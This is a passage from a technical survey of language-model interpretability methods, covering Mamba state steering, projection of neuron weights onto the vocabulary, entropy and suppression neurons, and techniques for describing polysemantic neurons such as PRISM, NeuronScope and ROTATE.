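If the model uses the directions that the state lens finds, editing them should change its output. Wang and Reid began with the swap from the Anthropic paper, which exchanges the amounts of two concepts. This can push the model the wrong way. Suppose the aim is to promote "Brazil", and the state has −3 units of the "Canada" direction and 1 unit of the perpendicular "Brazil" direction. Swapping the values leaves 1 unit of "Canada" and −3 of "Brazil".

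Their alternative, sign-guarded steering, uses the size of the "Canada" value but ignores its sign. In the example, it subtracts 3 units of "Canada" and adds 3 units of "Brazil", which leaves −6 and 4. They compared the two methods on prompts that ask the model to name a member of a category, such as a country. An edit succeeded if it brought the new word into the model's top five predictions. Out of 335 trials on Mamba-2, these numbers succeeded:

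| Part edited | Swap | Sign-guarded steering |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 120 | 291 |
| State | 1 | 258 |
| Both | 114 | 333 |

Random edits of the same size as the guarded ones succeeded at most four times, so the direction of an edit matters. But the guarded edits may also have been larger than the swaps. When Wang and Reid limited the guarded state edits to a small fixed size, only 49 of the 335 succeeded, although 332 moved the new word up the ranking.

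Making a model say a word is easier than making it reason with the concept the word names. When Wang and Reid replaced "Einstein" with "Newton" in a question about a first name, the models answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". In Mamba-3, guarded edits to the state alone produced the requested answer on 16 of 90 two-step questions. When Wang and Reid also edited the residual stream, the model gave the requested answer to none of the 90 questions, and in 74 cases it output the new concept itself. The low success rates are partly expected, because the unedited Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the original questions correctly.

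The most direct evidence suggests that the model does not need these directions. Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the most active lens directions from Mamba-2's state at each token, throughout the middle half of the network, and all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct. The model may still have had the same information in the residual stream or in other parts of the state.

### Reading only the residual stream

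The residual stream of a recurrent model can show what the model represents at a given token, but a concept's absence there doesn't mean the model no longer holds it. Checking earlier tokens only partly solves this. In the Space Needle example, the residual lens shows that Mamba-2 had "Seattle" available at "Needle", but not whether the model still had it at "northern border". In a transformer, a later layer could use attention to retrieve the information from the earlier position, whereas Mamba has to carry it forward, mostly in the state.

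The problem also affects the many current models that mix recurrent layers with attention. *Beyond K/V Caches* (2026) describes how the Qwen3.5 models, for example, alternate attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, a recurrent type that keeps a state matrix of fixed size. NVIDIA (2026) lists Qwen3.6-27B as using the same mixture, and the model page *Qwen3.6 27B GGUF* reports three Gated DeltaNet layers for every attention layer, so 48 of its 64 layers are recurrent.

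Wang and Reid nevertheless use Qwen3.6-27B as a transformer reference. They report only 0.7 readable words for it on the list test, citing their earlier *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*. That figure covers only the residual stream, so it can't show that Qwen retains fewer words than Mamba. Nanda's partial reproduction of Anthropic's results used the same model and the original Jacobian lens, which doesn't read the recurrent state either.

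## Projecting a neuron's own weights onto the vocabulary

Vocabulary projection applies the unembedding matrix to a single neuron's output vector instead of a hidden state. This gives a list of the tokens that the neuron promotes and suppresses, using only the weights and without running any text through the model. The list covers only the neuron's direct effect on the prediction, and some neurons act almost entirely through indirect effects.

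### The direct effect

A neuron with activation a adds a × w_out to the residual stream. Let r be everything else in the final hidden state, s the divisor in the final normalisation, and u_t the vector for token t in the unembedding matrix. Leaving aside the normalisation's learned multipliers, which one can build into u_t beforehand, the token's logit is

logit(t) = (u_t · r) / s + (a / s) × (u_t · w_out)

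The last factor, u_t · w_out, is the token's score in the projection. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022) calls it the static score because, unlike the activation and the divisor, it is the same for every text.

In the toy model that completes "The capital of France is", the final hidden state is (1, 5, 7) and the divisor is 5. Suppose one neuron, with output vector (−1, 0, 1) and activation 3, contributed (−3, 0, 3) to that state. The vector for "Paris" is (0, 1, 2), so the neuron's score for "Paris" is 0 × (−1) + 1 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2, and the neuron raises the "Paris" logit by 3 × 2 / 5 = 1.2.

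| Token | Score | Change in logit | Probability without the neuron | Probability with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −2 | −1.2 | 16% | 3% |
| a | −1 | −0.6 | 19% | 6% |
| Paris | 2 | +1.2 | 42% | 79% |
| London | 0 | 0 | 23% | 13% |

"London" loses probability even though its score is zero, because "Paris" takes a larger share of the total. If the activation were −3, as it can be in a gated neuron, every change in the logits would have the opposite sign.

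These figures keep the divisor at 5, but removing the neuron would change it. The hidden state would be (4, 5, 4) and the divisor 4.36, so the probability of "Paris" would be 45 percent rather than 42. This difference is small here, but it can make up most of a neuron's effect.

The formula also leaves out a neuron's influence on later layers, even though the neuron's main effect may be to activate another neuron there. As with the logit lens, an early layer may also represent information differently from the final layer. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise treating a projection as an approximation of what the final layer can decode linearly.

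### Does the promoted token come next?

If a neuron detects a pattern in the text and helps predict what follows, the token it promotes most should often come right after its activating snippets. Geva and colleagues tested this in their 2020 study. For each of the model's 65,536 neurons, they compared the highest-scoring token in the projection with the token that followed the neuron's top prefix in the training text.

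In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11, the share of matches rose quickly to 3.5 percent. A random token from the vocabulary of about 270,000 would match 0.0004 percent of the time.

That baseline is too easy to beat. About one in 20 words of ordinary English is "the", so a rule that always guessed "the" might do as well as the neurons. A better control would compare each neuron's top token with the token that followed another neuron's prefix. The increase with depth is harder to dismiss, and the rank of the true next token also improved through the layers.

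The researchers then looked at the 100 neurons whose projections put the most probability on a single token, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of them, the promoted token followed at least one of the neuron's top 50 prefixes. These are some of the 46:

| Layer | Promoted token | End of one matching prefix | Share of the top 50 that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | part | "owing in large" | 92% |
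| 16 | line | "one ship of the" | 84% |
| 15 | each | "when bees and wasps resemble" | 68% |
| 12 | jail | "sentenced to twenty days in" | 4% |

A share of 4 percent is only two prefixes, so "jail" counts as a match although 48 of the neuron's top prefixes continue differently.

One reason for the low agreement is that neurons act together. In at least 68 percent of examples, the top token of a layer's combined output was not the top token of any single neuron in the layer. In 60 percent of the exceptions, the token was a common word such as "the" or "of", which is easy to predict.

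### Lists of promoted tokens

An output vector can be meaningful without predicting the next word. In their 2022 paper, Geva and colleagues sampled ten neurons per layer from the same Wikipedia model and from GPT-2 small. Graduate students looked for patterns shared by at least four of each neuron's 30 highest-scoring tokens. One GPT-2 neuron promotes "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "burgers", and another promotes "which", "whose", "whom" and "wherein".

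This time the students also labelled, as a control, lists made from random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones. In the Wikipedia model, 55.1 percent of the real neurons' top tokens fitted a pattern, compared with 22.7 percent for the random vectors. In GPT-2 the figures were 37 and 16 percent. Patterns of meaning covered 24.9 percent of the top tokens in GPT-2's real lists, compared with 4 percent in the random ones.

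The patterns appeared in every layer. The tokens that early neurons promote rarely come next in the text, but many of these neurons' projections are still coherent. A difference in format therefore can't fully explain the low agreement in layers 1 to 10. The true share may also be higher than the students found, because they had to recognise patterns such as "villages in Europe near rivers" from isolated words and fragments, which took them 8.5 minutes per list on average.

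Geva and colleagues also asked whether MLP layers choose a word by promoting it or by suppressing its rivals. In a larger GPT-2, they looked at the ten neurons that contributed most in a layer. When a token rose to the top and stayed there, the highest score it received from any of the ten averaged 8.5 and the lowest averaged −4.9. When a token lost first place, these averages were 4.0 and −3.6, and the mean score was close to zero. Tokens seem to lose first place mostly because others overtake them. In the last few layers, however, the leading token received strongly negative scores.

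To test whether the lists predict what the model writes, the researchers hand-picked ten GPT-2 neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5 to 30.8 percent. The model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, with its perplexity rising from 21.7 to 25.3. Ten neurons selected by an automatic toxicity rating reduced the toxic share only to 52.7 percent.

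### Why the weights resemble words

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024), in *Backward Lens*, give a reason to expect readable output vectors. Training changes each weight in the direction that reduces the prediction error. If the correct next token is "Paris" and the model gives it 20 percent, "London" 50 percent and "Rome" 30 percent, the error falls fastest when the final hidden state moves along

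0.8 × u_Paris − 0.5 × u_London − 0.3 × u_Rome

A training step adds a small multiple of this vector to the output vector of every active neuron in the last layer, in proportion to its activation. A neuron that repeatedly fires just before "Paris" therefore ends up with an output vector that points towards "Paris". Residual connections carry the same vector back to earlier layers, where the training signal also includes terms from the layers in between. This may partly explain why projections are often clearer in later layers.

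The same step changes the neuron's input vector differently, by adding or subtracting copies of the hidden states that the neuron received. The input vector therefore comes to resemble the contexts in which firing was useful. Katz and colleagues call the whole process "imprint and shift". Their derivation ignores normalisation and covers a single update, while a trained neuron results from a very large number of updates that may have pulled it towards different tokens.

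### The neuron for "an"

A model that outputs one token at a time has to choose between "a" and "an" before it outputs the noun. In 2023, the winning team at an interpretability hackathon looked for the neurons behind this choice in GPT-2 Large. It was surprisingly difficult to find a prompt that made the model choose "an". They settled on a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gave "an" a probability of 64 percent. When they replaced "apple" with "lemon", "a" became more likely than "an".

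The logit lens showed the score of "an" rising sharply relative to "a" after the MLP in layer 31. The team then used activation patching, copying activations from the apple run into the lemon run, first one layer at a time and then one neuron at a time, and measured how much of the difference between the two runs each copy restored. Copying the whole MLP layer restored 49 percent, and copying only neuron 892 restored 50 percent. The layer's other neurons therefore had almost no net effect, at least for this pair of prompts.

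The neuron's output vector explains the result. It scores far higher for "an" than for nearly all other tokens, and the few exceptions include other spellings such as "An". The neuron adds a vector close to the one for "an" to the residual stream.

One pair of prompts can't show what a neuron usually does, so the team ran about ten million tokens of varied text through the model. The more strongly the neuron fired, the more often "an" was the model's top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. But the model predicted "an" only about 1,500 times in text that contained the word 12,000 times. The experiment therefore explains how the model predicts "an", but not why it misses so many places where the word occurs.

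Patching also doesn't show that the neuron is necessary. Other GPT-2 neurons have fairly high scores for "an", and Shilov and colleagues later found six neurons in Llama that could substitute for one another on the same task.

The team then searched for other neurons specific to one token. A neuron in layer 28 that seemed specific to "though" had a much messier relation to the model's predictions, because it also promotes "however". The search worked better when the team required that no other neuron have a similar score for the token and that no other token have a similar score from the neuron. In each of the five best pairs by this measure, the neuron's activation was strongly related to the model's prediction.

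### Projecting the other weights

The unembedding matrix can multiply any vector as wide as the residual stream, including a neuron's input vector. *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* (Dar, Geva and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to all the weight matrices in a transformer's layers, mostly in GPT-2 medium. Projecting an input vector gives the tokens whose directions would make the neuron fire if the hidden state contained them.

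An attention head's weights give a table instead of a list. Each entry is for a pair of tokens and estimates how much attending to the first would raise the score of the second. With GPT-2's vocabulary, the table has about 2.5 billion entries, so Dar and colleagues looked only at the 50 largest entries for a few selected heads. Some heads paired fragments of the same word, and others paired words by gender or geography.

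In about 5 percent of neurons, the top 100 tokens for the input vector and the top 100 for the output vector have at least 15 in common. Two random lists would share about 0.2 tokens on average, so overlaps this large are not coincidences. For the other 95 percent of neurons, the tokens in one list don't reliably predict those in the other.

Dar and colleagues also fine-tuned a small GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative and projected the changes in its weights onto the vocabulary. The changes to the input vectors often gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but the changes to the output vectors did not, which the researchers found curious. The imprint-and-shift account suggests an explanation. Because the training target was a class rather than a word, the output vectors had no target token to move towards, but the input vectors still took in copies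 of the reviews' hidden states.

The researchers also used the projections to compare models that share a vocabulary and to transfer information between them. In two BERT models trained from different random starting weights, each layer's projected weights best matched those of the same layer in the other model, while the raw weights showed no such pattern. For the transfer, they used the vocabulary to translate hidden states from GPT-2 medium into a form that the top layers of the film-review classifier could use. Without further training, three of 11 attempts reached about 70 percent accuracy, where guessing would give 50, and the rest did no better than chance. The shared vocabulary is therefore at best a rough way to transfer information between models.

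### Reading Llama's neurons in seconds

Projection takes very little compute. In *Flash Interpretability*, Davies (2025) projected an input vector, w_in, for each of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B in under ten seconds on one graphics card. This takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 30,000 tokens, whereas the snippet collection for Llama-3-8B required 512 million tokens.

To find neurons for a given word, Davies compared the word's probability in each projection with the average probability of the top 100 tokens. For "dog", neuron 1,442 in layer 26 stood out, and its other top tokens included "puppy" and words for dog in other languages. For "California", neuron 313 in layer 32 stood out, and it also had high scores for "Sacramento" and "LA".

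Davies then fixed these neurons at chosen values. After "My favourite animal is", large positive values raised the probability of "dog" above 90 percent, and large negative values brought it to zero. With the neuron fixed at 145, the chat version of the model talked about dogs every time it was asked for its favourite animal, although one answer praised a breed called "houndshounds". The fixed values ranged from -500 to 500, whereas the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B never went much beyond 5, so the experiment shows what the neuron can do at extreme values and is weaker evidence of its normal role.

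Setting the California neuron to large negative values, rather than positive ones, made "California" almost certain after "I live in". Reading only a neuron's input vector can therefore mislead, because it indicates what the neuron detects but not what it adds to the residual stream. This neuron's output vector may point away from "California", in which case a negative activation would promote the word. If Davies fixed the value before the neuron's gate was applied, a slightly negative gate could also have reversed the sign. Projecting the output vector would help to decide between these explanations.

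Rarer concepts often have no neuron of their own. The search for "Dumbledore" found a neuron for "wizard", and when Davies fixed that neuron at a high value, the model named wizards as its favourite characters but never Dumbledore. Sherlock Holmes, however, did have a dedicated neuron. Most labels also stayed the same after fine-tuning, since 75.4 percent of neurons had the same top token in the base and chat versions of Llama.

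In another 2025 experiment, which projected output vectors in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, many neurons gave nothing readable. Among 20 neurons from layer 13, one had several spellings of "coming" as its top tokens, with a highest score of 0.312, and another had versions of "det", with a highest score of 0.225. Many of the rest had scores below 0.11 and unrelated tokens, such as "Lak", "OK" and "igrants". Strong matches were more common in later layers.

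A high top score is a useful sign that a neuron is readable, but neurons with low top scores can be readable too. The list for one of the 20 neurons included "disconnected", "connection", "connect" and "disconnect", although its highest score was only 0.087. The experimenter ranked tokens by the absolute size of their scores, so the lists don't show whether a neuron promotes its tokens or suppresses them. When a list mixes several unrelated groups of words, researchers can try to split the neuron's weights, as Avrahamy and colleagues do.

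### Sorting neurons by the shape of the projection

A program can sort token lists by how their scores are distributed, which helps because there are hundreds of thousands of lists, too many for anyone to read. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes prediction neurons, which promote a small set of related tokens, suppression neurons, which lower the scores of such a set, and partition neurons, which promote one part of the vocabulary and suppress the rest.

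Three standard statistics separate them. Variance measures how spread out the scores are. Skew is positive when the extreme scores are mostly high and negative when they are mostly low. Kurtosis is large when a few scores lie far from the rest, and is 3 for a normal distribution. Simplified versions of the three types would have these values:

| Scores | Type | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
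| 1 for 1% of tokens, 0 for the rest | Prediction | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| −1 for 1% of tokens, 0 for the rest | Suppression | 0.01 | −9.8 | 98 |
| 1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | Partition | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In GPT-2 medium, one prediction neuron promotes whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. A suppression neuron lowers the scores of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and a partition neuron separates tokens that begin with a space from those that don't.

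Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, and near the very end suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern in five GPT-2 medium models trained from different random starting weights, and largely the same one in five Pythia models. The pattern refines the earlier finding that MLP layers work by promoting tokens, and fits the negative scores that Geva and colleagues saw in the last layers.

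Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the scores of years is most active just before a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several prediction and suppression neurons, each with different small errors, together give a better estimate than one could.

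The study's main purpose was to find out how many neurons recur when the same model is trained again from a different random start. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through the five models. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model with the most highly correlated activations. They averaged these correlations and subtracted the average they got with random mixtures of neurons. If the difference was above 0.5, they called the neuron universal.

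In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) passed the threshold for universality, compared with 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M and 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small. The researchers acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and a model could represent the same concept with a different mixture of neurons each time it is trained. But the neurons that passed were unusually easy to interpret, and in the later layers almost all of them were prediction, suppression or partition neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) reports that such neurons appear early in training and mostly stay universal, especially in the later layers.

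### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons have large output vectors but almost no effect on any token's score. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) noticed neurons that were active on every input and called them regularization neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium. The neuron's weights were among the largest in the model, yet its projection onto the vocabulary had the lowest variance of all. Weight decay would probably have shrunk those weights during training if they did nothing useful.

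Gurnee and colleagues called such neurons entropy neurons, because fixing one at a high value made the model's predictions more spread out while mostly preserving the order of the tokens. They suggested that these neurons act through the final normalisation. Suppose the toy model has a fourth entry that every token's vector multiplies by zero, and a neuron with output vector (0, 0, 0, 1) raises that entry from 5 to 18. The normalisation divisor then rises from 5 to about 10, which roughly halves every logit and lowers the probability of "Paris" from 79 to 54 percent, though "Paris" stays in first place. The neuron's projection would not show this effect, because its score for every token is zero.

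Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, showed that such a neuron can exist in real models. They ranked the directions of GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional residual stream by how much the unembedding matrix scales them. The matrix shrank roughly the last dozen close to zero. The entropy neurons' output vectors lay almost entirely in the space spanned by these directions.

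The researchers then measured how much of each neuron's effect came from changes in the divisor. They fixed a neuron at its average activation and recorded how much the model's prediction loss changed, then repeated the test while keeping the divisor at its original value. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the six entropy neurons, keeping the divisor constant removed much of the effect, in some cases nearly all of it. The usual calculation of direct effects also holds the divisor constant, so anyone relying on it would wrongly dismiss these neurons. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

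One of them, neuron 2,378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small, seems to limit the loss from confident mistakes. In one text, the model wrongly assigned a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes", and the neuron fired and reduced the loss. On tokens the model predicts correctly, the same neuron makes the loss slightly worse. It also becomes more active when a passage repeats and the model can copy the next token from earlier in the text. When the researchers kept its activation from rising during the repetition, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 percent.

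Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's score according to how common it is. Projection can detect this effect, but it is easy to misread. Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia-410M suppresses common tokens and promotes rare ones. This moves the model's predictions closer to the overall token frequencies in its training text, though one would expect the opposite, probably because the model otherwise predicts common tokens more often than they occur.

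Neurons in earlier layers can act through attention instead. Many attention heads put nearly all their attention on the first token when the text lacks the pattern they respond to. The vector they copy from that token is usually small, so the head has little effect. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that control whether a head does this. When one neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium fires, a head in layer 5 attends more to the first token and adds less to the residual stream. They found the neuron by multiplying neurons' output vectors by the head's weights instead of the unembedding matrix, then confirmed the effect by removing the neuron's contribution from the head's input.

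## Neurons with several meanings

If a neuron has several unrelated meanings, a single list of promoted tokens or a one-sentence description can leave out most of them. The top snippets may look so consistent that researchers don't notice the omission. Some researchers sort the evidence into groups before describing it, and others split the neuron's weights into parts. A third group prefers to replace neurons with features learned by a second network.

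### One unit, four corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed that consistent snippets can be misleading. BERT is a transformer from Google that reads a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. The researchers ran 624,712 sentences through it and kept the final hidden state at a marker placed before each sentence, a vector of 768 numbers. They call each entry of this vector a neuron, although it belongs to a hidden state and not to an MLP's inner vector.

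The sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. Among the Quora questions, unit 221 had its highest values on questions about the meaning of songs. Among the question-answering passages, its top sentences began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In the novels, its top sentences described people taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these corpora would have found a clear label for the unit, but the label would have differed from corpus to corpus.

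To check that unit 221 was not a fluke, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. They knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. To count, a pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for one unit | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
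| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

Random directions, which here are random mixtures of all 768 units, gave clear patterns as often as single units did. A clear pattern in the top ten is therefore no evidence that a unit is special. Across the four corpora, the annotated units averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes. One is that each corpus covers only a small part of the language. A simple linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's corpus from its hidden state, so the top sentences in each corpus come from different regions of the hidden-state space. This explains why the patterns differ between corpora, but not why they exist.

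The researchers attribute this to BERT giving similar sentences similar hidden states. If one question about a song has a high value on some unit, other questions about songs will probably have high values too, even if the unit has nothing to do with music in general. To test this, the researchers compared the similarities among a unit's top sentences with the similarities between each top sentence and its nearest neighbours. The two sets overlapped more when annotators had found a pattern (0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1) than when they had not (0.010). The difference is statistically clear, but both numbers are low, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

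The remaining cause is differences between annotators. One found 0.56 patterns per set on average and another found 1.6, which suggests that some of the patterns depended on the annotator's judgment.

In the Quora data, the most unusual 1 percent of sentences also filled 48 percent of the places in the units' top-ten lists, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 units. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers left the unusual sentences out.

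Some units seem to track something general. The researchers divided each corpus into fifths by a unit's value and checked whether a word became steadily more common from one fifth to the next. This happened in all four corpora for 0.8 percent of unit-word pairs, about 25 times the rate expected if the corpora were unrelated. A trend across a whole corpus may not appear in the ten sentences with the highest values.

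The finding that random mixtures did as well as single units may not carry over to MLP neurons. An MLP applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but no such function acts on the individual entries of BERT's hidden state, so the finding isn't very surprising there. The problem with corpora applies to any unit, and testing a description on text from a second source is an easy precaution.

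### Meanings that never reach the top

A perfectly representative corpus would not solve the problem if one meaning activates the neuron less strongly than another. Suppose a neuron responds to cooking and to sailing, and each topic occurs at a million positions in the corpus. Its activations on each topic are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but they average 6 on cooking and 3 on sailing. The 20 highest activations will nearly all be above 10, and the chance that any of them comes from sailing is less than one in a million. Even a list of 1,000 snippets would almost certainly contain no sailing. Yet on an average passage about sailing, the neuron adds half as much of its output vector as on one about cooking, which could easily affect the model's prediction.

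Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) found something like this in real models in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, which also uses "neuron" for an entry of a hidden state. They took text with known labels, such as news articles on four topics, and looked at each neuron's activations separately for each topic. In Llama-3.2-3B, a neuron's activations for one topic were close to a normal distribution. The distributions for different topics had different averages and overlapped little in the neurons that responded most strongly, but they overlapped heavily in the weakest neurons.

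In one unit's range of activations on technology news, articles about microchips fell near the centre. Articles that mixed technology with business, such as one on subscription plans for Wi-Fi, fell near the upper end, and articles that mixed it with sport or world news fell near the lower end. Haider and colleagues tried to suppress a topic by changing a unit only when its activation fell within that topic's usual range. Compared with switching off the unit entirely, this reduced the damage to other topics by up to 25 percentage points, or up to 14 in Llama.

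This is good evidence that the level of an activation carries information, but weaker evidence that a unit has several separate meanings. A unit that measured only how commercial a text is would also have different average activations for sport, technology and business. Because the researchers chose the topics in advance, it is hard to distinguish the two cases with their method.

### Sorting the evidence

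The most direct remedy is to group a neuron's snippets before describing them. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) does this with 1,000 snippets per neuron. The snippets are spread evenly over the top 1 percent of the neuron's activations, so they include many that a list of 20 would miss. A second model converts each snippet into a vector that represents its content, and a standard algorithm sorts the vectors into five clusters. A language model then describes each cluster from its 20 most activating snippets.

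For example, the clusters for one neuron in GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI had listed as possibly monosemantic, suggested that it responds to quantities, to personal experiences and opinions, and to words such as "a" and "an". The method always makes five clusters, even for a neuron with one meaning, so it also measures how similar the five descriptions are and treats very similar ones as a sign of a single meaning.

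*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* checks the descriptions by having a model write texts to fit them. The score is the probability that the neuron activates more strongly on such a text than on an ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average. The best of five descriptions taken from other neurons still scored 0.65, because picking the highest of five scores raises the average. Averaged over all five, the neuron's own descriptions scored 0.65 and those from other neurons 0.52. As a set, the descriptions capture something about the neuron, but some of the five probably have little to do with it.

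*NeuronScope*, from January 2026, sorts explanations instead of snippets. GPT-4o reads a neuron's top snippets and writes long explanations that include every plausible trigger. It then breaks these into single conditions, such as "activates on the symbol #", and a clustering algorithm groups conditions with similar meanings. The condition nearest the centre of each cluster becomes a draft description. In up to five rounds, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions' scores and writes eight new versions, and the program keeps the best.

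The score is a simulation score, with a fine-tuned Llama as the simulator. The researchers tested 200 of the most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Model | Meanings per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.57 |

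Revision raised scores in every layer, by about 0.05 in Llama and up to 0.10 in the other two models. Some gain was almost inevitable, because the program picks the best of up to 40 candidates by the same kind of score that it reports. The revised descriptions were scored only against the unrevised version of the same method, so the results don't show that several descriptions predict a neuron better than a single good one.

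The number of meanings is also doubtful. One Llama neuron fires on the names of towns such as Corvallis, Pullman and Rolla, all of which have universities. The older pipeline of Choi and colleagues gave it one description, about American cities and the institutions associated with them. *NeuronScope* lists three meanings (the word "Rolla", towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world), but these are three guesses at how broad one meaning is. For another neuron, an early draft mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute", but none of the six final descriptions does. Since all the drafts come from strongly activating text, the method would also miss the sailing passages.

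### Splitting the weights

Avrahamy and colleagues work on the neuron's weights, so they don't have to choose snippets. Their method, ROTATE, searches near a neuron's weight vector for vectors with a clearer vocabulary projection than the neuron's own.

Their measure of clarity is the kurtosis of the token scores, which is also what makes prediction and suppression neurons stand out:

Kurt(z) = average of ((z − μ) / σ)⁴ − 3

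Here z is the list of token scores, μ is their average and σ their standard deviation. Subtracting 3 makes the value zero for a normal distribution. To show that kurtosis is a useful guide, the researchers examined neurons that others had identified as standing for a single concept. The median such neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and 95 percent in OLMo-7B. In a later OLMo model, kurtosis was near zero before training and rose sharply early on, so high kurtosis reflects something the model learned.

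ROTATE starts from a weight vector w and searches for a vector v that minimises

loss = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v)

where U is the unembedding matrix and λ sets the balance between the two aims. The first term rewards a peaked projection, and the rest penalises moving away from the neuron.

Suppose a vocabulary has 1,000 tokens. Direction A gives a score of 1 to ten tokens about riding, direction B gives 1 to ten tokens about schools, and all other scores are zero. A and B are perpendicular and equally long, and the neuron is A + B. With λ = 0.5, the losses are:

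| Vector | Kurtosis | Cosine with the neuron | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B, the neuron itself | 45 | 1 | −1.91 |
| A + ½B | 63 | 0.95 | −2.03 |
| A alone | 95 | 0.71 | −1.99 |

Both other vectors score higher than the neuron, so the search moves towards A. The mixture A + ½B scores highest, which shows that the vectors ROTATE finds can be mixtures.

The program moves w by reflecting it, as in a mirror:

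v = w − 2h(h · w) / |h|²

The vector h sets the angle of the mirror, and the program adjusts h step by step to lower the loss. A reflection changes a vector's direction but not its length. For example, with w = (3, 4) and h = (−2, 4), the reflection of w is (5, 0). A single reflection isn't a rotation, but two in a row make one, and using two gave almost identical results.

Each v is called a vocabulary channel. After finding one, the program masks the tokens whose scores are far from the average, so they no longer count towards the kurtosis. In the example, a cut-off of six standard deviations would mask the riding tokens, and the program would find the school tokens in the next round. Without masking, the program rediscovered the same channel in nearly every round, and 20 rounds accounted for 19 percent of the length of w, compared with 78 percent with masking. The researchers ran 50 rounds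 for each weight vector. When they started again from other random values of h, they found much the same channels, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matching pairs.

For example, one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B fires positively on text about negative and positive quantities, such as comparisons in computer code, and negatively on phrases like "it wasn't until 1817". Its gate vector has one channel for "negative" and another for "until". Its output vector has channels for the words "negative" and "positive", which the neuron promotes when it fires positively, and others for "wasn't", "until" and "waiting", which it promotes when it fires negatively.

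In Gemma, 97.1 percent of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 in the neuron's own projection. Their median rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000, close to the 128,000 expected for random tokens. Avrahamy and colleagues conclude that channels reveal tokens that an ordinary projection does not. But the search may also have picked up tokens that have little to do with the neuron, since adding an unrelated, sharply peaked direction to w could raise its kurtosis too. Tests with real text are therefore needed to show whether the channels belong to the neuron.

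For these tests, a language model described each channel from its top tokens and the texts that activate it most. It then wrote 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 unrelated ones. A channel passed if the neuron fired significantly more strongly on the sentences that fit. In a second test, a judge model saw a text that activates the neuron and had to pick the description of the matching channel from five, four of which belonged to other neurons. The comparison was with sparse autoencoder features, chosen for their similarity to the neuron's gate vector. The researchers described these features in two ways, and the table gives the better result:

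| Model and layer | Channels that passed | Autoencoder features that passed | Random baseline | Correct matches, channels | Correct matches, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, 18 | 71% | 49% | 25% | 55% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 22 | 58% | 46% | 20% | 49% | 41% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 4 | 46% | 34% | 17% | 55% | 42% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 18 | 47% | 37% | 24% | 60% | 49% |

Guessing would give 20 percent correct matches. Channels had higher pass rates than both kinds of feature description in every comparison (0.46 to 0.71 against 0.33 to 0.49), but more than half of the channels in Gemma failed. The autoencoders were also used outside their training task, which was to reconstruct hidden states rather than explain a neuron's weights.

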